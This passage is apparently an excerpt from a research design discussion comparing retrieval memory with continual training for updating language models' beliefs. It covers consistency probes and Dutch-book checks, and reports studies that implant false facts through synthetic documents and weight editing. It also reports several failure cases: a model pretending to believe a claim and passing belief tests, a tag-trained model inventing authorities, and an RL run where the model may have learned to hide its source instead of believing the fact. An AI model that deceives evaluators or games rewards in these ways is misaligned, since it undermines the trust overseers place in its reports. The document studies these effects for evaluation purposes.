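A probe is copy-solvable if a system can answer it by repeating a span of the evidence. The designer can find such probes with a span extractor, a small question-answering model that can only mark where an answer starts and ends in a passage. The designer runs it on the oracle evidence for each probe and flags the probe if the marked span matches an accepted answer. Searching the evidence for the answer's words would flag too many probes, because a passage that names three towns contains the answer to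 many questions that require reasoning.

A weak extractor will miss some copy-solvable probes, so it is safer to run two extractors and flag a probe if either succeeds. Extractors will fail on nearly all yes/no probes, but a model can get these right half the time by guessing, so the designer should balance the yes and no answers. If the evidence names only one port, an extractor may find "Calder" even when the question is meant to take several steps. The flag is correct because a language model could take the same shortcut, and the designer can fix the probe by adding other ports to the evidence for both routes.

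A trained model can recite sentences too, so the extractor should also search the weight route's training text.

The designer then reports the contradiction rate separately for pairs with two, one or no copy-solvable probes. The question about the Orrin ferry's port is copy-solvable, but the one about the tourist in Weyburn isn't. If retrieval does better only on pairs where both probes are copy-solvable, the result mainly shows that it copies well.

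A model can copy a new answer from its context and still keep its old belief. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, gave small models false sentences such as "Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Americas, according to records". They chose cases where a model copied the false answer but gave the true one (here, Antarctica) when the sentence was absent. They then added a vector to the model's internal state at the position of the copied word. This brought back the true answer in up to 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B on one set of questions, so the old belief was evidently still in the weights. The prompt told the models to copy from the context, so the experiment doesn't show how often they copy without being told to.

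Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, measure how much an answer depends on the passages. They use perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. With P_E for the answer's perplexity without the passages and P_C for its perplexity with them, their formula simplifies to:

dependence = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C)

A score near 1 means that the passages made the answer much more probable. In one test, an answer based on the passage scored higher in about 92% of possible comparisons with an answer that wasn't. But a correct inference from a passage also raises the score, so this measure can't replace the extractor.

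### Questions whose answers have to fit together

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing responses to different inputs. Hase and colleagues applied this idea to belief updates by scoring paraphrases separately from facts that follow from the update. A designer can use five families of related questions:

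| Family | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Which port does the Orrin ferry leave from? Which island does the Calder ferry serve? | Both right / first right |
| Composition | The ferry leaves only from Calder. Calder's harbour closes in January. Can a visitor take the ferry in January? | Combined question right / both single facts right |
| Constraints | If the ferry leaves only from Calder, nobody can board it in Weyburn. | Constraints violated / constraints that apply |
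| Probability coherence | How likely is it that the ferry leaves from Calder? How likely is it that it doesn't? | Distance of the sum from 1 |
| Choice | Should a visitor staying in Weyburn book a taxi for the morning of the ferry? | Taxis booked if the port is Calder − taxis booked if it is Weyburn |

Reversed questions favour retrieval because the sentence in the prompt contains both names, so the model can usually copy the answer, whereas a trained model has to recall the first name from the second. Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity test showed how large this gap can be, and that it closes when the training text includes reversals. The designer should therefore report results on reversed questions separately. The evidence must also support the reversed answer. For example, "The Orrin ferry leaves only from Calder" doesn't rule out a second ferry from Calder to another island, so both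 routes need a sentence that rules it out.

Questions that require combining two facts are harder to answer by copying, particularly if the system learned the facts in different sessions. The question about January mentions the ferry but not Calder, so a search may find the sentence about the port and miss the one about the harbour. The trained model doesn't depend on a search, but it may never have processed the two facts together. Oracle evidence favours retrieval because it puts both sentences side by side. For the storage question, the generator that writes the training text should see one session at a time, so that it can't include the combined conclusion.

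Dividing by the number of cases where the model gets both single facts right separates failures to combine facts from failures to know them. But it scores each route on a different set of facts, so the designer should also report the share of all combined questions answered correctly.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the product rule to check a system's confidence in such questions:

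P(both steps right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given the first)

If a system assigns 90% probability to its answer about the port, and 80% to its answer about the closure given that port, it should assign 72% to both steps being right. The probability it assigns to the final answer can be higher than 72%, because a wrong step sometimes leads to a right answer, but it shouldn't be lower.

### Counting broken constraints

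Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, wrote rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and checked a model's true/false answers against them. A rule applies only if the model accepts its condition, and the model violates the rule if it then rejects the conclusion:

inconsistency = violated constraints / applicable constraints

If a system accepts the conditions of four rules about the Orrin ferry but rejects one of the conclusions, its inconsistency is 1/4. The data set has 2,612 constraints and 12,525 labelled facts about 85 animals and plants. Some of these constraints have exceptions; for example, not every dog has a tail. With invented facts, the designer can write rules that have no exceptions.

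A model can avoid being marked inconsistent by answering "no" to every question. The conditions of these rules are positive statements, so the model accepts none of them, and its inconsistency is 0/0. As with abstention, the designer needs to report how many constraints applied. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores badly, because it says that a swallow is both a bird and a fish.

BeliefBank is also a memory system. It stores the model's answers and uses two methods to improve them. A constraint solver changes the answers that clash most with others, and a feedback step adds three related answers to the prompt for the next question. In one example, the model answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but changed its answer to "no" when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner and colleagues report that the two methods made the system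 more consistent and more accurate.

However, the solver could work against new beliefs. It searches for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty for changing an answer rises with the model's confidence in it. Suppose Maya has moved to Denver, and the new belief "Maya lives in Denver" has a weight of 0.9 but clashes with two old beliefs that each have a weight of 0.6 (all invented numbers). Changing both old beliefs adds a penalty of 1.2, while changing the new one adds only 0.9, so the solver rejects the new belief and produces answers that are consistent but wrong.

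Any route that includes such a solver will have an advantage on constraint scores. The designer should allow a solver for the system question, which compares complete systems, but leave it out for the storage question, where the score would otherwise measure the solver. Without a solver, retrieval should do well on constraints that mention the ferry by name and worse on those the search can't connect to it.

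### Probabilities that fit together

A system's probabilities for related claims are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. These three are easy to test:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1, if exactly one of the three is true

Anyone who breaks these rules and bets accordingly can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in language models' answers about one event described in two ways, two events where one includes the other, and an event and its complement.

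Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how inconsistent a model's probabilities are by the largest profit that a gambler could guarantee per unit staked. They asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. A gambler who bets a third of a unit on each separate range, and a third against the combined range, gains 0.011 whatever the return is.

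The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while a standard measure of forecasting error varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent, so coherence can't replace accuracy as a measure.

In further tests on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence, so each probe in the invented experiment needs its own session. Irrelevant notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Retrieval may therefore be at a disadvantage on these checks because its prompts contain more text. The irrelevant-passages arm can measure this effect.

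Training may have an undeserved advantage, because repeating a fact many times can push a model's probabilities towards 0 or 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) explains that when a system is this confident, its probabilities for a claim and its negation have little room to miss a sum of 1. The paper compares Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B on 480 claims and their negations. Jev's sums missed 1 by 0.064 on average and Qwen's by 0.293. Confidence did not explain this gap, because the misses were still 0.028 and 0.257 among pairs where the two models' probabilities for the claim were within 0.10 of each other. A designer can match pairs from retrieval and training in the same way.

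The method of reading out a probability also affects measured consistency. Qwen's 0.293 came from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. When the model wrote its probability as a number, the miss fell to 0.122, and the sums were on average too high instead of too low. Retrieval memory and continual training therefore need the same readout. The prompt should also give both the same role, such as "you are a travel adviser", since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) argues that a system's probabilities needn't agree across different roles.

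The choice of score can favour or penalise confident systems. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) counts a check as failed if a bettor could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 from the inconsistent forecasts. This score is more sensitive to errors at probabilities near 0 and 1, so it would tend to penalise confident systems, whereas measuring how far the probabilities' sum is from 1 tends to favour them. The plan should name the score in advance.

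Some rules are too easy to satisfy. A system that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 passes the first two rules but fails the third, because its probabilities for three mutually exclusive claims sum to 1.5. The test should therefore include such sets of claims, for example that the ferry leaves only from Calder, only from Weyburn, or from neither. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models broke the conjunction rule on at most 10% of items, and three of them never broke it, so this rule may not distinguish retrieval memory from continual training either. The same models failed 28% to 33% of checks on whether their probabilities moved in the right direction as a dose changed.

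Coherent probabilities can still fail to reflect the new evidence. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) tested for this by editing a statement into the weights of a language model with 83 million parameters. It then compared the model's probabilities for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" with those of a Bayesian model that had updated on the same statement. This test is stricter than coherence, but it needs a full probability model of the facts, which is practical only in a small artificial world.

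### Choices that depend on the fact

A choice probe gives the system a task in which the right decision depends on the new fact. If the Orrin ferry leaves from Calder, a visitor staying in Weyburn needs a taxi in the morning. If it leaves from Weyburn, the visitor can walk. The designer writes both versions of the fact and compares the decisions:

choice effect = share booking a taxi when the evidence says Calder − share booking one when it says Weyburn

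If the shares were, hypothetically, 80% and 30%, the effect would be 50 percentage points. A system that always books a taxi scores zero, and copying "Calder" doesn't help because neither port is a possible answer. Asking which town to sleep in would be a worse probe, since a model could pick the town mentioned in its prompt.

The weight route needs a separate training run for each version. The designer can give each run the Calder version of half the facts and the alternative version of the rest. The two runs also give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

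Testing the model's choices may favour continual training in a complete system. A request to plan the whole trip may have little in common with the sentence about the port, so retrieval may miss it, and an agent may not search its memory at all before booking. Oracle evidence favours retrieval instead, because including a single sentence about a port in the prompt hints that the port matters. Putting that sentence among other true facts about the trip would weaken the hint.

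### New belief, old belief or neither

Accuracy and consistency need separate scores, because a system's answers can be consistent with each other but based on an outdated fact. For facts that replace older ones, the designer sorts each answer by the belief it fits. If Maya asks which state's tax to save for, "Colorado" fits the new belief, "Massachusetts" fits the old one, and "Texas" fits neither. Farahani and colleagues scored their models against both the original and the planted answer, which gives the first two categories. Some probes, such as whether Maya owes federal tax, have the same answer under both beliefs, so the designer leaves them out of these counts.

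The share of answers that match the new belief measures accuracy, and the other two categories help explain the errors. Answers that match the old belief suggest that the model didn't learn the update or that the search returned an outdated entry. Answers that match neither may be guesses or may come from interference by other facts, as when O'Neill and colleagues' models answered with material from a later fact. Most of the 200 invented facts don't replace an old belief, so this sorting needs a separate set of facts that change.

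Consistency depends on how the new-belief answers are spread over the facts. Suppose that two systems each give the new belief on half of all probes and the old belief on the rest, with ten probes on each of 200 changed facts. Any new answer conflicts with any old answer about the same fact. Ten probes make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and if k of the ten answers fit the new belief, k(10 − k) of those pairs disagree. These results are invented:

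| | Split on every fact | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New-belief answers, out of 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New-belief answers per fact | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 on half the facts, 0 of 10 on the others |
| Disagreeing pairs per fact | 25 of 45 (56%) | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| Facts with the new belief on all ten probes | 0 | 100 |

These systems have the same accuracy, but the all-or-nothing system has fully integrated 100 facts and the split system none. If each answer were a coin toss, about 50% of pairs would disagree, so the split system is slightly less consistent than chance.

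The 0% needs the other rows beside it, because on half the facts the all-or-nothing system is consistently out of date.

Comparing all 45 pairs gives a more stable result than comparing five fixed pairs. With five new and five old answers, one, three or all five of the fixed pairs will disagree, depending on how the designer happened to pair the probes. The disagreement rate for a single fact could be 20%, 60% or 100%.

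*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports accuracy on the original wording, average accuracy over all wordings, and the accuracy of the most common answer. The last measure can hide a split belief, since a system that gives the new belief on six probes out of ten would count as right. The designer should therefore also report for how many facts the system gives the new belief on every probe.

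### BeliefShift measures beliefs about users

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, March 2026) tested whether retrieval helps a model follow a user's changing opinions. The test has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated the user's current opinions, once from the current conversation alone and once with five earlier conversations also retrieved.

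Retrieval from the earlier sessions raised the average score for following changes based on evidence by 0.09, and the score for noticing and reconciling contradictions by 0.07. The average score for resisting drift, meaning opinion change without new evidence, rose by only 0.02 according to the paper's text, or 0.01 according to its results table. Myakala and colleagues conclude that retrieval gives a model access to old beliefs but not the judgement to interpret them.

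That conclusion is plausible, but the drift score is weak evidence for it. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual opinion. If the user's opinion doesn't change, the similarity is zero and the model gets a perfect 1, whatever it estimates. If the opinion changes and the model follows it exactly, the score is about 0.

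*BeliefShift* also concerns users' beliefs rather than the model's own. A model can correctly estimate that a user distrusts vaccines without distrusting them itself. The test didn't include a model with memory trained into its weights either, so it can't show whether such a model would drift less.

A designer can catch faulty formulas by scoring a few dummy systems before the experiment. One dummy gives the same answer to everything, another always gives the old belief, and a third returns whatever the span extractor marks. If any of them scores high, the measure needs fixing.

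### Grading without seeing the route

Suppose a system replies, "The Orrin ferry leaves from Calder, so the tourist can board in Weyburn." This reply would pass O'Neill and colleagues' lenient grading but fail their strict grading. The designer should record both marks and use the strict one for the contradiction rate. Lenient marks may favour retrieval, since a model that quotes its retrieved passage states the fact even if the rest of its answer ignores that fact.

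Software can mark port names and yes/no answers. Longer answers, such as travel plans, need a person or a language model as judge, and a judge who expects one route to do better may mark it more generously. Before judging, the designer should remove citations, quoted passages and phrases such as "according to the document" or "as far as I remember" from both routes' answers, so that only the system's own conclusion remains. The lenient mark should also be based on this cleaned text, because a pasted quotation could otherwise earn it.

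*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* prompts a language model with two answers to judge whether they are consistent. This works for paraphrased questions, whose answers should contain the same information. For the Orrin pair, the judge also needs the two questions and the fact that Calder lies outside Weyburn, because "Calder" and "yes" don't conflict on their own.

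Accuracy should be judged separately, with the correct answer supplied to the judge. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova cite earlier work on finance questions in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Judges need the correct answers to questions about invented ferries because they could not answer those questions on their own.

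To check the blinding, the designer can give the judges a sample with equal numbers of answers from both routes and ask them to guess which route produced each one. They should be right about half the time. If they do much better, something in the wording still gives the route away. A language model can then reduce every answer to a short statement in a fixed form, such as "boards in Weyburn: yes", and a person can check a sample of these against the originals.

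## Testing how far a belief reaches and how well it withstands challenge

An assistant may say that the Orrin ferry leaves from Calder, then take it back when the user asks "Are you sure?", even though the user has given no new evidence. The probes described so far would miss this because they don't include challenges to the model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model uses the fact in distantly related inferences, keeps it under challenge, and represents it internally like a known truth.

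### Twenty-four false facts, implanted in three ways

The 24 facts vary in plausibility. Nine are blatantly false, like the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and five are more subtly false, like the claim that young children dream only in black and white. The other ten concern events shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true.

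They then implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a small part of the weights to link a subject to a new object, for example linking cakes to an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F. For training, they trained an adapter on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact, about 20 million tokens, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

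Distant inferences were tested with tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both the prompted models and the ones trained on documents used the false temperature in these tasks, but the directly edited models mostly didn't. Blatant falsehoods were harder to implant with any of the methods.

The researchers challenged the models on a fact by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, by asking them to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and by having Claude argue against it for four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test of six facts with Qwen3-32B, which reversed its position while reasoning in at most 10%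 of cases.

Even some trained beliefs appeared only with some kinds of question. The model trained on cubic gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. By the working definition of belief, that model had not fully integrated the new law.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activity. It classified most facts implanted by prompting or by documents as true, except the blatant falsehoods. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained classifiers to tell these apart. The classifiers detected most of the false facts, but failed on document-trained facts about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

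A classifier may succeed by picking up the style of the generated documents, which used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The simpler classifier also didn't distinguish prompting from document training, so internal tests are at best a secondary measure for comparing the two routes.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't change a model's underlying beliefs. Their evidence supports this for prompts that try to persuade a model of things it has reason to think false. It is weaker evidence about retrieval memory, whose entries are usually true and often concern things the model never learned. The two methods also differed in information and exposure, since prompting used one prompt and training used 40,000 documents.

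### Facts that turn up where they don't belong

A belief can also reach too far. Without countermeasures, the models Slocum and colleagues trained brought up the implanted topic when answering distantly related questions. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each document with a marker that the model saw but didn't learn to produce.

Sutradhar and Roger measured a different side effect by asking models whether invented entities, such as the Ondari River, were real. The original Qwen3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.008 that they were, while models trained on documents about a single false fact assigned 0.343, although they had never seen these entities in training. A designer should therefore add some questions whose answers the new facts should not change, and some about islands that no document mentions.

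### Pretending to believe

A model can also answer as if a claim were true because it is pretending to believe it. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on four common measures of belief, two multiple-choice and two open-ended. It stayed at or near 100% in two further tests meant to challenge the belief.

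Slocum and colleagues gave a similar instruction and found that the model did much worse once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Challenges therefore exposed the pretence in only one of the two experiments, so passing a challenge is some evidence of belief but doesn't rule out role-play.

### A model trained to trust a tag

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a model believe facts in its prompt as deeply as facts it was trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing a tag that contained the relevant fact before each document. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or prompt as its source.

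On simple questions, the reported rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. An appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 for 100 facts, counting only answers that don't name the source, so the 0.65 and 0.86 figures may include some that do.

On several tests of distant inference, the tag-trained model came close to models trained only on the fact being tested. It did worse than they did under push-back, in which the user asks whether the model is sure and then claims that authoritative references contradict it. The tag-trained model asserted the false fact and held to it through both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

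The original model may have rejected most of the facts at the start, so the 0.6% doesn't show that it gave in easily. A designer should report how many conversations begin with the model asserting the fact, and in what share of those it still asserts the fact at the end.

The fact was in the prompt both before and after this training. Much of the shallowness that Slocum and colleagues found may therefore come from how a model has learned to treat its prompt, rather than from prompts as such. The storage question has to be answered separately for each model, because models may treat the same passage differently.

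Sutradhar and Roger also examined which words the model's internal activity pointed towards just after it read the tag. They counted how many of the ten strongest words at each layer were words such as "false" and "wrong". For false facts, the average was 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the tag-trained model, which is about the same as for true facts. However, when they put other false statements in the prompt, the average in the trained models was 0.31 to 0.34 without the tag and almost zero with it. The trained models may believe what is in the tag, or they may have learned not to check it.

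They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to stop the model from naming the tag. The share of conversations in which it held the fact rose from 47% to 55%. But the reward was nearly the same as the belief rate, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. One trial run reached a perfect belief rate while the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. In the invented experiment, neither route should be trained or tuned on the challenges in the final test, and at least one kind of challenge should be new to all the systems' builders.

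### The penalty for naming a source

Copy-solvable probes favour retrieval, but Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate penalises it, since a retrieval system that used every fact correctly and cited every passage would score zero. Their results show how much the rule matters:

| Model | Acts on the fact | Acts on it without naming the source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 40 facts | 0.57 | 0.32 |
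| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on 1,000 or 4,000 facts | about 0.9 | at most 0.2 |

The last row comes from a different test than the first two, so its figures can't be compared directly with theirs. In that row, the model acted on nearly every fact, but more than three quarters of those answers mentioned the prompt.

The rule makes sense for Sutradhar and Roger's purpose, because they want a fact to work like something learned in pretraining. People don't normally cite a source when they say that Paris is in France. A model that writes "the provided facts state" may be following an instruction, as the model in the honey experiment was, and might drop the fact once the instruction is removed.

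This test is too strict for belief integration in general, because it fails answers that honestly cite a source. A historian who remembers which archive a date came from doesn't believe the date any less. Knowing the source also lets a system give up a belief when the source turns out to be unreliable, and lets a user check the belief. The tag-trained model sometimes invented authorities to support a false fact, and the test can count such an answer as the model's own knowledge.

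Training can lose useful information about sources. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the blatant falsehoods but barely changed belief in the more plausible ones, even though the model recognised the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones also made little difference.

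A designer should therefore score use and attribution separately. The judge reads the answer with its citations removed, as in the blind grading of consistency, and marks whether it uses the fact. A second judge reads the original answer and records whether it names the right source, a wrong one or none. Some answers need a third mark because they report the fact without committing to it, for example "The note says Calder, but I can't confirm that." A choice probe can show whether the system still relies on the fact when it books the taxi.

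### When a system should change its mind

Slocum and colleagues treat a belief as deeper if it survives debate, but the beliefs they implanted were false, so a well-informed model should often have given them up. Whether a model should give up a belief also depends on the quality of the arguments against it. In one printed debate, a model trained to believe that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment in 2022 faced objections that the margin was narrow and the campaign's message was misleading. Neither objection is evidence that the amendment failed, so the model was right not to give in, even though its belief was false. The prompted model faced similar arguments and conceded that its account was problematic.

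The trained models' belief in the false version dropped substantially when they saw stronger evidence, a simulated web search that returned a detailed account of the true one. But on most kinds of facts, a search result supporting the false version moved the original model toward it about as strongly. The models seem to have deferred to whatever looked authoritative.

To tell good judgement from stubbornness or deference, the designer needs challenges of known strength. Bayes' rule gives the right response:

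odds after the challenge = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the challenge would be if the belief were false than if it were true, so here the odds are those against the belief. Suppose that the ferry leaves from either Calder or Weyburn, and that the documents come from a gazetteer that is right 95% of the time. The odds against Calder are then 1 to 19. A separate port register, whose errors are independent of the gazetteer's, says Weyburn. If the register is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the odds against Calder become 9 to 19. These are the results for several invented challenges:

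| Challenge | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Calder afterwards | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", asked after every answer | 1 | 95% | Calder |
| Register that is right 60% of the time | 1.5 | 93% | Calder |
| Register that is right 90% of the time | 9 | 68% | Calder, with less confidence |
| Register that is right 99% of the time | 99 | 16% | Weyburn |

Both routes need to know how reliable the gazetteer is, so that statement belongs in the training text as well as in the store. The challenge should state the register's reliability, and the prompt should explain that the first question follows every answer. The designer can then measure how well each route distinguishes strong challenges from weak ones:

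discrimination = share that switch after the 99% register − share that switch after the 60% register

A system scores zero if it always gives in to objections or never does. The designer should include some cases where the register agrees with the gazetteer, so that a system can't do well by treating every mention of the register as an objection.

In a retrieval system, the challenge may also change which passages the search returns. A message about a register in Weyburn could bring up notes on Weyburn and push out the sentence about Calder, so the model might change its answer because it no longer has the original evidence. It is fair to count this as a failure when testing the system question. To test the storage question, the designer keeps the original passages in the prompt throughout the conversation.

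### Better inference from the prompt, better resistance from training

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose models drew better inferences from documents in the prompt than from training on the same documents. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models also did well on distant inferences, but they fell behind when someone challenged the fact, a situation Lampinen and colleagues didn't test.

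The training text also differed. Lampinen and colleagues had to add inferences to theirs before training caught up, whereas Slocum and colleagues used varied documents that included consequences from the start. When Slocum and colleagues trained instead on paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on distant inferences. This suggests that how far the trained beliefs reached in their main experiment depended heavily on the variety of the documents.

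The experiments also used different kinds of facts. Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense facts contradicted nothing the models knew, so no existing knowledge conflicted with a sentence in the prompt. Most of Slocum and colleagues' facts contradicted the original training. A prompt leaves that older knowledge in the weights, and a challenge can bring it back, while training on thousands of documents weakens it. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it directly.

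A designer could test this by running the same challenges on two sets of facts, one that contradicts nothing the model knows and one that replaces something it already believes. If older knowledge undermines the prompt, weak challenges should reverse the model's answers under retrieval mainly on the second set. The 200 invented facts can serve as the first set, but the second needs facts that the model confidently gets wrong before either method is applied.

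## Comparing the routes over many updates

All the tests so far come soon after the system learned its facts. An assistant in daily use keeps learning, and each new session can damage what it learned before. O'Neill and colleagues' models lost many earlier facts over twenty writes. Training can also damage older general knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a stream of 1,000 trivia facts. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. The score fell by only 11% in a model with a memory layer, where training changed only the few slots most specific to each fact.

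A retrieval store doesn't lose old entries in this way, but it grows, and outdated entries compete with current ones in the search results. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that the ranking of memory designs reverses as users stay longer with a system. It also cites a system that maintains its own short notes. That system's accuracy on changed facts fell from 68% to 28% as conversations grew 24 times longer. A test after a single update would therefore miss much of the difference between the two routes in long use.

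### Asking the same questions again

The designer first fixes a stream of sessions and gives it to both systems. After each session, both systems record what they learned, and the designer saves a copy of each system and probes only the copies. Otherwise, a question about the Orrin ferry could add text about the ferry to the store or the training data and refresh the memory being tested.

The age of a question is the number of sessions since the system learned the fact being tested. Suppose the designer spreads the 200 invented facts evenly over 40 sessions and tests each fact at ages 0, 10, 20 and 30. Only the 50 facts from the first ten sessions could be tested at age 30 before the stream ended. Adding 30 sessions of other material at the end allows all 200 to be tested at that age, so the same questions appear at every age.

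The order of the sessions also matters, because a fact from the first session goes into a fresh adapter and an empty store, while a fact from the fortieth goes into an adapter that has changed many times and a full store. The designer should run the stream in at least three orders that move each fact between early, middle and late positions, keeping every update after the fact it replaces. Each order needs its own training runs, and some runs should repeat an order with a new random seed to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs.

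A comparison should report results separately for facts of each age. If the two routes lose facts at different rates, an average over all ages depends on how many questions the test includes for each age.

### Eight users over more than a hundred sessions

*Route to Remember*, by researchers at Amazon and George Washington University, is the most informative study of this kind so far. It uses HaluMem, a set of simulated user histories with 109 to 136 sessions each, and its test covers eight users and 1,438 questions.

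Both routes started from the same notes, in which Qwen3.5-9B recorded the main points of each session as dated sentences. The retrieval system, MemOS, stored these notes and put the best five in the prompt. For the weight route, the same model turned each note into practice questions. Some reworded the fact, some stated it wrongly and required a correction, and some asked about things the user had never mentioned and required a refusal.

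On-policy distillation then trained one adapter per user, session after session. The teacher was an untouched copy of the model with up to 12,000 characters of recent notes in its prompt. These are the shares of correct answers when each question first became answerable. The last column, calculated from the paper's results by category, leaves out the 339 questions about things the user never mentioned:

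| System | All questions | Without the never-mentioned ones |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled weights | 59.9% | 53% |
| All notes in the prompt | 51.9% | 46% |
| Raw dialogue in the prompt | 51.3% | 46% |
| Retrieval | 47.8% | 35% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.9% | 21% |

The distilled weights scored 12.1 points higher than retrieval (95% interval 9.4 to 14.8) and did better for each of the eight users. They also beat the untouched model when its prompt held as many of the notes as would fit, a setup close to the teacher they learned from. The researchers suggest three explanations, which they did not test: practice on many rewordings averages out errors in the notes, the student doesn't have to find its answer among hundreds of sentences, and the adapter retains facts that have dropped out of the teacher's prompt.

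The comparison with retrieval is not fully matched, and two differences favour the trained model. The practice questions used the same prompt template as the test, so the trained model had practised the format. The researchers also tried many training recipes, some of them on parts of the same benchmark, but report only one retrieval set-up in the main comparison. The comparison between distillation and plain fine-tuning is much better matched because both used the same practice data. There, the training method made a difference of 23 points.

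### What happens as the questions age

The researchers then asked the questions again every twenty sessions. The last column of this table shows a combined system, in which the trained model answers first and a checker compares its answer with the text store. If the store doesn't support the answer, the untouched model writes a new one from retrieved notes.

| Age in sessions | Questions | Distilled weights | Retrieval | Combined |
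|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 66.1% |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 56.2% |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4% | 40.1% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6% | 36.5% | 43.3% |

The paper puts the crossover at roughly twenty sessions, but retrieval was already 6.6 points ahead by then. A straight line between the first two rows would put it at about thirteen sessions. Since most of the trained model's decline came in the first interval, the real crossover may have been even earlier. Extra tests at ages 2, 5 and 10 would have located it.

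There are fewer questions at higher ages because only facts from early sessions can get that old. Part of the decline in each column may come from this change in the questions. The two routes answered the same questions at each age, so the comparison within a row is sound, but the shape of each curve is less certain. Separately reporting results at every age for the 178 questions that reached age 100 would remove this problem.

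Pooling all 4,428 answers reverses the headline result. The distilled weights then score 43.7%, and retrieval scores 46.1% according to the paper, or 44.4% if one adds up the rows above. The researchers rightly decline to use this average as their main result. For the system question, a designer can instead weight the ages by how often users ask about them. If every question concerned either the current session or one twenty sessions back, the weights would be more accurate overall as long as at least 35% of questions concerned the current session:

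6.6 / (12.1 + 6.6) = 0.35

A designer should also split the results at each age by type of question. The trained model's score on things the user had never mentioned rose from 81.7% at age 0 to 88.1% at age 100, but its score on questions that required several steps of reasoning or applying a fact to a new situation fell to zero. An overall score of about 32% therefore hides a nearly complete loss of the answers that matter most for belief integration. The model's responses also rarely indicated this loss. Between ages 0 and 80, the share of invented or wrong answers rose from 33.0% to 54.7%, while the share that left out the answer rose only from 7.1% to 12.9%.

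### How much the recipe matters

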